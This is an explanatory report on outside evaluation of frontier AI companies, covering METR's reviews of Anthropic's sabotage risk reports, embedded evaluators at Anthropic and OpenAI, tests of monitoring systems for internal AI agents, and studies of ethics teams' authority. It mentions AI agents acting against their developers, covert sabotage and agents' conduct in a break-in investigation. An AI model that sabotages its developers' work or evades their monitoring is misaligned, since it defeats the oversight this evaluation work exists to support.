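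OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Evaluators can do that only if they have time to test the version the company will release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with an earlier problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. That may well be true, but the institute couldn't verify it before launch.

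### Three levels of access

In January 2026, researchers proposed a taxonomy that separates evaluators' access into what they can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time they have. The taxonomy defines three levels of access, partly to give a definite meaning to the term "appropriate access" in a European Union code.

At the first level, evaluators have black-box access, meaning they send the model prompts and read its answers. The developer tells them very little about how it made the model. At the second level, they have grey-box access, which exposes some of the model's workings or lets them alter its behaviour, for example by training it a little further, and the developer gives them substantial information. At the third level, they have white-box access, which includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the developer gives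 them comprehensive information.

The main benefit of deeper access is fewer false negatives. An evaluator who can only send prompts may conclude that a model can't do something it would do after a few hours of extra training. The main drawback is weaker security, because every additional person or computer with access to the weights could leak them.

These levels suit tests of what a model can do. They are less useful for judging whether a company's safety argument for a model is sound, or whether the company follows its own rules. To judge those, an evaluator needs internal documents and conversations with employees at least as much as the weights. METR began doing this kind of work at Anthropic in 2025.

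### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, written in the summer of 2025, assesses the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work or act against its wishes in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rates the risk as very low but not quite negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations that its safety framework might later impose, and published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

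METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. Its reviewers saw unredacted internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. They could therefore judge the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and they thought the removals were justified. Both organisations revised their texts during the review, so it improved the document, but it is not known to have changed the models. METR acknowledged that its method would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. It could not independently check much of what Anthropic's employees told it.

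METR's next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had published the report on 11 February and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published separate reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

Publishing both reviews is a small but clever safeguard. If an evaluator published only its review of the final draft, a company could submit a weak argument, fix it with the evaluator's help and get a favorable review. Readers wouldn't know how good the company's reasoning was before the evaluator checked it.

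### A conclusion without enough support

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical of Anthropic. In its February risk report, the company had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

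A small survey can rule out little. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 employees answer and none thinks the model could replace a researcher. Even if they were chosen at random from a large staff, as many as 14% of their colleagues might think it could, since 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14 is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This figure accounts only for sampling error. If employees in general are poor judges of how much the model helps them, surveying all of them would not solve the problem.

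METR's other large objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. A model that makes researchers much faster could be dangerous well before models can replace them entirely. This turned out to be the more important criticism, because within months Anthropic's research had sped up a great deal without full automation.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The review is therefore reassuring about Opus 4.6 but not about Anthropic's method for assessing the next model, because Anthropic will have to decide whether to release that model without months of public use to draw on.

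Anthropic planned some changes to the report in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took them into account and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review was also partly out of date by then, because it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model Anthropic had announced in April.

### Four companies and two tests of monitoring

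METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything else that was important to its conclusions. Readers can use that statement to judge how far to trust the published argument, which they could not do with a list of redacted paragraphs. There is no clear sign that the exercise changed anything at the four companies, but it showed that competitors would accept the same kind of review over the same month.

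A narrower assignment had more visible results. METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and published an account in March. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for similar work. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

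OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. This is probably the best example of outside evaluators changing something inside a company, though the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the fixes.

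### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's most consequential review concerned the speed of Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring activity within its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not reached this threshold.

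METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees on a wide range of subjects agreed in advance with Anthropic. Anthropic withheld a few relevant items it considered too sensitive, but METR called the access unprecedented.

On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old rate. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research had probably caused most of the acceleration.

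METR had also compared the public version of the August report with a private one and with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For example, Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was within 2% of the company's own threshold, and the uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than 2%. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without access to the private figures.

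### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

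The debate after publication shows how the redactions limited outside criticism. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one large training run might explain part of the jump in test scores, in which case progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic had left visible. Both may be right, but Ord could not assess the redacted evidence, and Shlegeris was in effect asking readers to trust it.

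Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied for the company. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing what drove the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" and increase the danger. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his statement in full. He admitted that the information was also commercially valuable, but his argument is serious and doesn't depend on that. It would be stronger if someone with no stake in Anthropic had decided which passages were too dangerous to publish. McCandlish is the company's responsible scaling officer, the nearest thing it has to a safety executive, so the person responsible for keeping Anthropic to its safety framework was also defending its redactions, in the month that it planned to sell shares to the public.

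In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi suggested that Congress ask for the unredacted report. Having someone with some authority read it confidentially would address most of McCandlish's objection, since rivals would learn nothing.

Within a week of METR's publication, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do. METR may have hastened the admission, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without help. McCandlish had promised on the day METR published that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its framework, and the company had begun the work with METR because it expected research to accelerate.

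The effect on people outside Anthropic is easier to see. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a much smaller speed-up, said he had been seriously wrong. METR had told the public something important that a company's own report had obscured, while there was still time to act on it.

### The argument over who edits the reports

By then both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to go further and host embedded evaluators. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had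 moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that it normally redacted confidential information.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, since METR reviews several competitors. METR is also an attractive target for thieves. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The companies discussed barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, and having employees watch the evaluators at work. But an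 employee who watches the evaluators can also see which colleagues talk to them.

Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluator on 15 October, with only METR in the highest. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. To prevent leaks, the six may not share their work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

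OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In the table, the Anthropic terms come mainly from CNA, and the OpenAI terms mostly from the companies' announcements as Zvi quoted or described them. Terms marked "Unclear" are not clear from the public accounts.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication and redaction | Payment |
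|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow reviews, here one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | Unclear | Unclear | No approval needed; evaluator can publicly dispute redactions | Unclear |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR, six people) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Unclear | Much like a colleague's | No veto; redactions only in narrow, preset categories, which METR can publicly dispute | None |
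| OpenAI, Apollo (six people) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months | Approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of tests done after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Approved researchers | No public results about internal-only models | Unclear |
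| OpenAI, Goodfire | Studying models' internals to monitor and debug training | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI | Unclear |

METR does not take payment for its work. Donors pledged it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they meter use, and that it relies on these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could lose that access and those tokens by offending a company.

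The October terms would have limited Anthropic's redactions more than the terms METR had agreed separately for the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. Under the October terms, Anthropic must point to a category fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. How much this helps will depend on the categories. If one covers details of how Anthropic trains its models, the company could remove much of the same evidence again.

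Anthropic's lowest tier also falls short of the company's own standards. Anthropic said that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Until that changes, it might be fairer to call SecureBio a consultant.

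### How far OpenAI fell short of the pledge

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, but the November agreements do not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

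OpenAI also restricted the questions. It acknowledged that METR's first assessment would cover less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. Within the chosen training run, METR can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of the terms the article criticises appear in the announcements.

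The rules on talking to employees may do the most harm. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The second rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or misunderstood, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The first rule is worse because an employee with bad news can't discuss it with Apollo until OpenAI has been involved. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier after a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, so few employees are likely to volunteer information. By contrast, Axon's ethics board could hear from employees without learning their names, and METR had asked in October for private interviews with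 staff.

OpenAI defended the agreements by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators get training data, source code and unreleased models, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also said that the agreements supported its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence. Those commitments differ from Altman's promise and are probably easier to keep.

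The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not match an arrangement its main competitor had announced a month before. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI's restructuring, called the METR scope extremely narrow but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

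Zvi noticed that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's practices. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is the second assessment planned with Transluce, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions. If it goes ahead, an outsider might see what happened after a safety team reported a problem.

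"Assessor" may be the wrong word for Goodfire, whose researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Zvi thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work could be very useful because OpenAI can still change a model during training, but it also means Goodfire will be helping to build the models it assesses.

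### Six people and the comparison with banks

Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, who can spot risks before they harm the public. It conceded that the comparison was imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened Anthropic's case, because big banks host teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

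METR had already run into this problem at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the agents' behaviour. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

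A team of six evaluators may be quite good at discovering that a company habitually ignores warnings, but very bad at finding a single ignored warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can read a random 5% of the company's incident records. They have a 5% chance of seeing a lone alarming record, but if the same failure occurs in 30 records, they have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of seeing at least one. Employees who tell the evaluators where to look can improve those odds far more than a seventh evaluator could, which is another reason the approved lists matter.

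The difference in authority matters more than the difference in numbers. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose them, negotiate their access or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and METR's strongest sanction at Anthropic is to publish and to say which redactions it thinks are unjustified.

A company that selects its own evaluators can favour lenient ones without asking anyone to change a finding. METR's record is some evidence against this worry. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and in October Anthropic still gave it the best access of any evaluator. Three weeks later, shortly before the planned share sale, METR published another unwelcome conclusion about the company. But METR is well known and has donors, so it depends less on being invited back than a newer organisation does.

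SecureBio is in that position now, as it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards. Making that decision depend on Anthropic's opinion of the review gives SecureBio a reason to be gentle, even if nobody intends that. Anthropic could largely remove this incentive by publishing, before the review is finished, what an evaluator has to do to move up a tier.

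## What studies of practitioners found about authority and timing

Famous cases are a biased sample of safety work, because a company that quietly fixes a product doesn't make the news. Researchers have tried to get a fuller picture by questioning people who do this work, usually with a promise of anonymity.

### Product managers and the fourteen-fold figure

Product managers set a team's priorities and prepare its product for launch, so engineers and ethics specialists tend to see them as the people they must convince. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers how they saw their own role. They interviewed 25 in the United States, four-fifths of whom worked in the technology industry. A large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to its employees and partners, and interviewees recommended others. The researchers then used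 Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to survey 303 people who had listed product management as their field. Only about half of these respondents called themselves product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Google funded the research.

About 80% of the survey respondents had taken at least one step to use generative AI responsibly. The most common was protecting private data (47%), which one person can do without asking permission. Audits of AI tools (25%) and adversarial testing such as red teaming (14%) usually need money, staff and approval from above. Some interviewees said that promotions depend on shipping products, so nobody gains by slowing one down. The survey percentages are rough. Lack of clarity about what responsible use means was a difficulty for 77% of respondents, yet 27% reported no difficulties at all, so at least about 4%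 must have given both answers.

Smith and colleagues found a ratio of 14.44 for the link between having a company policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. For leadership commitment, the ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 across eight practices. Their summary applies the 14.44 figure more broadly, saying that leadership commitment and company principles make some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely.

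The figure is also a ratio of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 5% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing. At companies with a policy, the figures would be

odds = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 14.44 ≈ 0.76

probability = 0.76 ÷ 1.76 ≈ 43%

In this example the testing is eight to nine times as likely, not fourteen times. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001, which is consistent with a 95% confidence interval as wide as roughly 3 to 70.

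A one-time survey can't show that the policy caused the testing. A company may start red teaming first and write the policy afterwards, or it may do both because its product could badly embarrass it. Smith and colleagues controlled for company size and industry but not for how risky each product was. They suspect companies may introduce policies and testing together as parts of one strategy. Respondents who think well of their employer may also tick more boxes in both lists. Better evidence would come from comparing companies before and after they adopt a policy, as researchers did with banks that had to appoint a risk officer.

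### Earlier interviews with specialists

AI ethics was barely a profession in late 2019. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, and 11 of them volunteered for the work outside their official jobs. Most of the 26 said their employers acted only after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators.

Companies then created more official positions, but *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that the people in them still had to rely on persuasion. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examined whether ethics teams were changing products. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) looked beyond technology companies to committees that review algorithms in finance and health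 care.

| Study | People interviewed | When | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, mostly in the US | Late 2019 | Recommendations from other interviewees |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mainly ethics workers at technology companies | Around 2022 | Messages to more than 150 people, and referrals |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 AI ethics professionals at eight US technology companies | February to July 2023 | LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups and referrals |
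| Hadley and colleagues | 17 mostly technical staff in industry, government, universities and nonprofits | July to September 2023 | Direct contact with 35 people, two conferences, social media and referrals |

### Who could stop a launch

Most of the specialists could measure a problem but couldn't make anyone fix it. One scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study joined a major product three months before its release and got the message, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so a written process doesn't prove that reviewers have any power. Two participants said their companies had already known about flaws that made the news after generative AI products were released. In the first section's formula, those cases had a high chance of detection but a low chance of action.

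The specialists generally thought product managers held the power, but the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed disagreed. They saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior management, and some assumed another team had already checked the product. Each group may underrate its own influence, since it is more comfortable to believe that someone else decides. But if both are broadly right about their own lack of power, senior executives hold the power to stop a launch. That is a stronger argument for giving a safety specialist a place among them than for adding another reviewer lower down.

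High rank may not be enough to secure staff for responsible AI work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and reports that even middle and senior managers who work on responsible AI often assign new staff to product and model development instead. This fits the objection that safety executives come to adopt the company's priorities, although these managers may have had little choice.

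Some specialists do not want a veto. Several of those who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues saw their job as supplying good information. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and the benefit to users. By contrast, several groups at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. But the participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, and a veto is easy to recommend in a design exercise that cannot delay a real product.

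Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people, eight of whom described a review board at their organisation. Five of the eight boards could stop a project, and all five were in health care or finance. The other three, in government, the technology industry and health care, had no power to make decisions. The difference is most likely because banks and health organisations were already regulated and their staff were used to having their work checked. The eight people may have described fewer than eight boards, because the researchers did not record employers' names and the two boards in finance sound almost identical.

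A board with power can work quickly. One interviewee in finance said that approval was almost instant for low-risk algorithms and took two weeks to a month for complicated ones. But in health care, approval could take more than a year for an algorithm that worked with electronic patient records.

Four interviewees said that one person at their organisation, such as a chief data officer, could approve algorithms. This made decisions faster and responsibility clearer. But interviewees also thought that one person might have too much work, too narrow a range of knowledge or a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement could stop working when that person left. Three of the four organisations also had a board, which could compensate for some of these weaknesses.

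### How late the reviewers arrived

Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that reviews went well when product teams consulted them while still forming the idea. More often, teams came to them after training a model and shortly before launch. One philosopher thought most of the resulting anger was avoidable, because teams objected mainly to hearing major suggestions so late.

Late review also changes what reviewers ask for. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had learned that product teams nearly always thought about ethics at the very end, and so focused on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending that a team collect new data. Another described a list of blocked words that a company hurriedly introduced before publicly demonstrating new products, and that broke other systems at the company.

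The software study described earlier found no consistent penalty for late fixes, but it could not count the better fixes that reviewers never proposed because they knew it was too late.

More recent research suggests that companies have improved, at least internally. Deng and colleagues found that dedicated roles and routine procedures had become more common since 2023. In several studies from 2024 and 2025, teams were looking for possible bias while still defining the problem their product should solve. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously. A change in who agreed to talk could explain differences between separate studies, but it can't explain this result because the people were the same.

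Outsiders still become involved late in product design. According to Deng and colleagues, companies usually involve users after settling a product's main features, and often only indirectly, through employees who study how people use it. Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, described attempts to bring in outside experts that failed because the budget was too small and the timetables didn't match. Managers were also reluctant to show outsiders unfinished features without clear rules for controlling the risk. Employee reviews therefore seem to have shifted to earlier stages of design more quickly than outside criticism has.

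### Depending on one sponsor

Several of the ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied got much of their money and staff from particular leaders who believed in the work and could support them in arguments with product teams. One participant warned that a team's work "can be wiped out overnight" if the people in power change their minds. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and some after their interviews. One company dismissed a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work.

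Reorganisations can also reduce a team's influence, even if it loses no staff. An intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months because of constant reorganisations. Specialists who depend on persuasion may have to start again each time with people who don't know them.

One remedy is to make the review part of something the company already does. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees mentioned this as a condition for success more often than they mentioned support from leaders (ten against six). At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, responsible AI review had become another step before release, alongside the checks for privacy, security and accessibility. A new executive would probably find such a step harder to abolish than a separate team.

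A drawback of integration is that teams that justify their work as legal compliance or product quality find it hard to raise other concerns. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". A product manager who worked on fairness told them there was virtually no way to get a fix approved if it hurt the product and the company faced no near-term legal risk. Another participant said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. This seems to be the closest thing to a veto that anyone had in these studies of technology companies.

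More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. These studies are not all independent confirmations of the earlier interviews, because the review includes the work of Rakova and colleagues, and many of the researchers asked similar people similar questions. But the complaint still appears in studies from 2024 and 2025, after the jobs had become more formal.

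### The risk to people who object

An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave left the company where he had started the AI ethics programme. He expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before or after a launch, and saw no protection for himself if he reported it. He also thought companies were putting this pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions. Another interviewee, a woman of colour, said the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups, and others thought such people faced more hostility when they spoke up.

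Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for complying and said she would discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet them. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and objected to an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she reportedly searched her work messages for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. The company said she had broken its code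 of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

The dispute with Gebru was about a research paper rather than a product launch, so it offers little evidence about who controls products. But accounts of it conflict in much the same way as accounts of OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, and may have left colleagues just as wary of speaking up.

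Evidence from other industries suggests that this fear is common even among people who speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the whistleblowers in its sample were insiders, about four-fifths of whom were mid-level employees or executives. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in 40% to 80% of cases. Four of the 30 people received death threats. The sample includes only people who reported, so these fears are probably at least as common among those who stayed silent.

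Written policies on raising concerns offer limited reassurance. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for its speak-up culture, noting that it refers to such a policy but doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation.

### Whether the products became safer

Interviews can show how a process works from the inside, including things that leave no record, such as a reviewer's decision not to ask for better data. They are a poor guide to how often something happens. Only about one in six of the people Ali and colleagues contacted gave an interview, and many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those with the most damaging stories may have been the least free to, so it is hard to know whether the interviews make companies look better or worse than they are.

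People who do take part may still hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons employees might censor themselves in front of outside reviewers. One is that employees may all benefit when a model launches or the company's value rises. The paper recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews, which would also help academic researchers but can't reveal what an employee never noticed.

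The companies often don't know whether their reviews work. Nearly everyone Hadley and colleagues interviewed had difficulty defining success for a review board. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one treated the absence of public failures as success. Even the number of problems caught is ambiguous, because it rises both when reviewers improve and when products get worse.

Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments. A company could run one on the timing of product reviews by randomly choosing which products get a review at the design stage and which get only the usual late one. People who didn't know each product's group would then count serious flaws in the six months after launch. If 20% of products had a serious flaw after a late review and 10% after an early one, the company would need about 200 products in each group for an 80%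 chance of detecting the difference. Few companies launch that many AI products in a year, but a large one might reach that number by counting individual features, or several companies could pool their results.

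## What laws and company frameworks now require

In the interviews with practitioners, the closest thing to a veto was a legal requirement. By December 2026, parts of both proposals had become requirements for the largest AI developers, but no rule in force gives a safety executive a veto or makes a company consult outsiders while it is still deciding what to build.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety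 and security, and Meta refused.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework that explains, among other things, who is responsible for risk. The Code distinguishes four responsibilities. Companies have some freedom in assigning these, but the Code describes one arrangement that counts as compliance. In that arrangement, a board committee oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research and products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how others handle their risks and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone similar provides assurance that the whole process works.

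Of these rules, this one comes closest to the first proposal. It gives the monitoring executive rank and some independence, but no power to stop a release. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety could not fill the post under this rule, so OpenAI must either have someone else in it or defend a different arrangement.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if others have already shown that a comparable model is safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

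Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, for example to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code is less clear about what counts as adequate. It calls for "appropriate" access and allows three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) match these to the three levels of access described earlier. They read "best practice" as the lowest level, black-box access, which they think may be enough for a minor update but not for a large jump in capability.

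The Code requires companies to run lighter tests throughout development and a full risk assessment before release. They must settle their framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the Code covers models rather than the products built on them, so it would not have applied to the Taser drone or Microsoft Recall.

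The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access models, order recalls and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those penalties are for breaking the Act, not the Code. The Act accepts internal testing, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough.

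### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, and describe how the company makes sure its staff carry it out and how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, the company must also publish a report on its risk assessments and on how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require companies to hire outside evaluators, so in principle a company could report that none took part.

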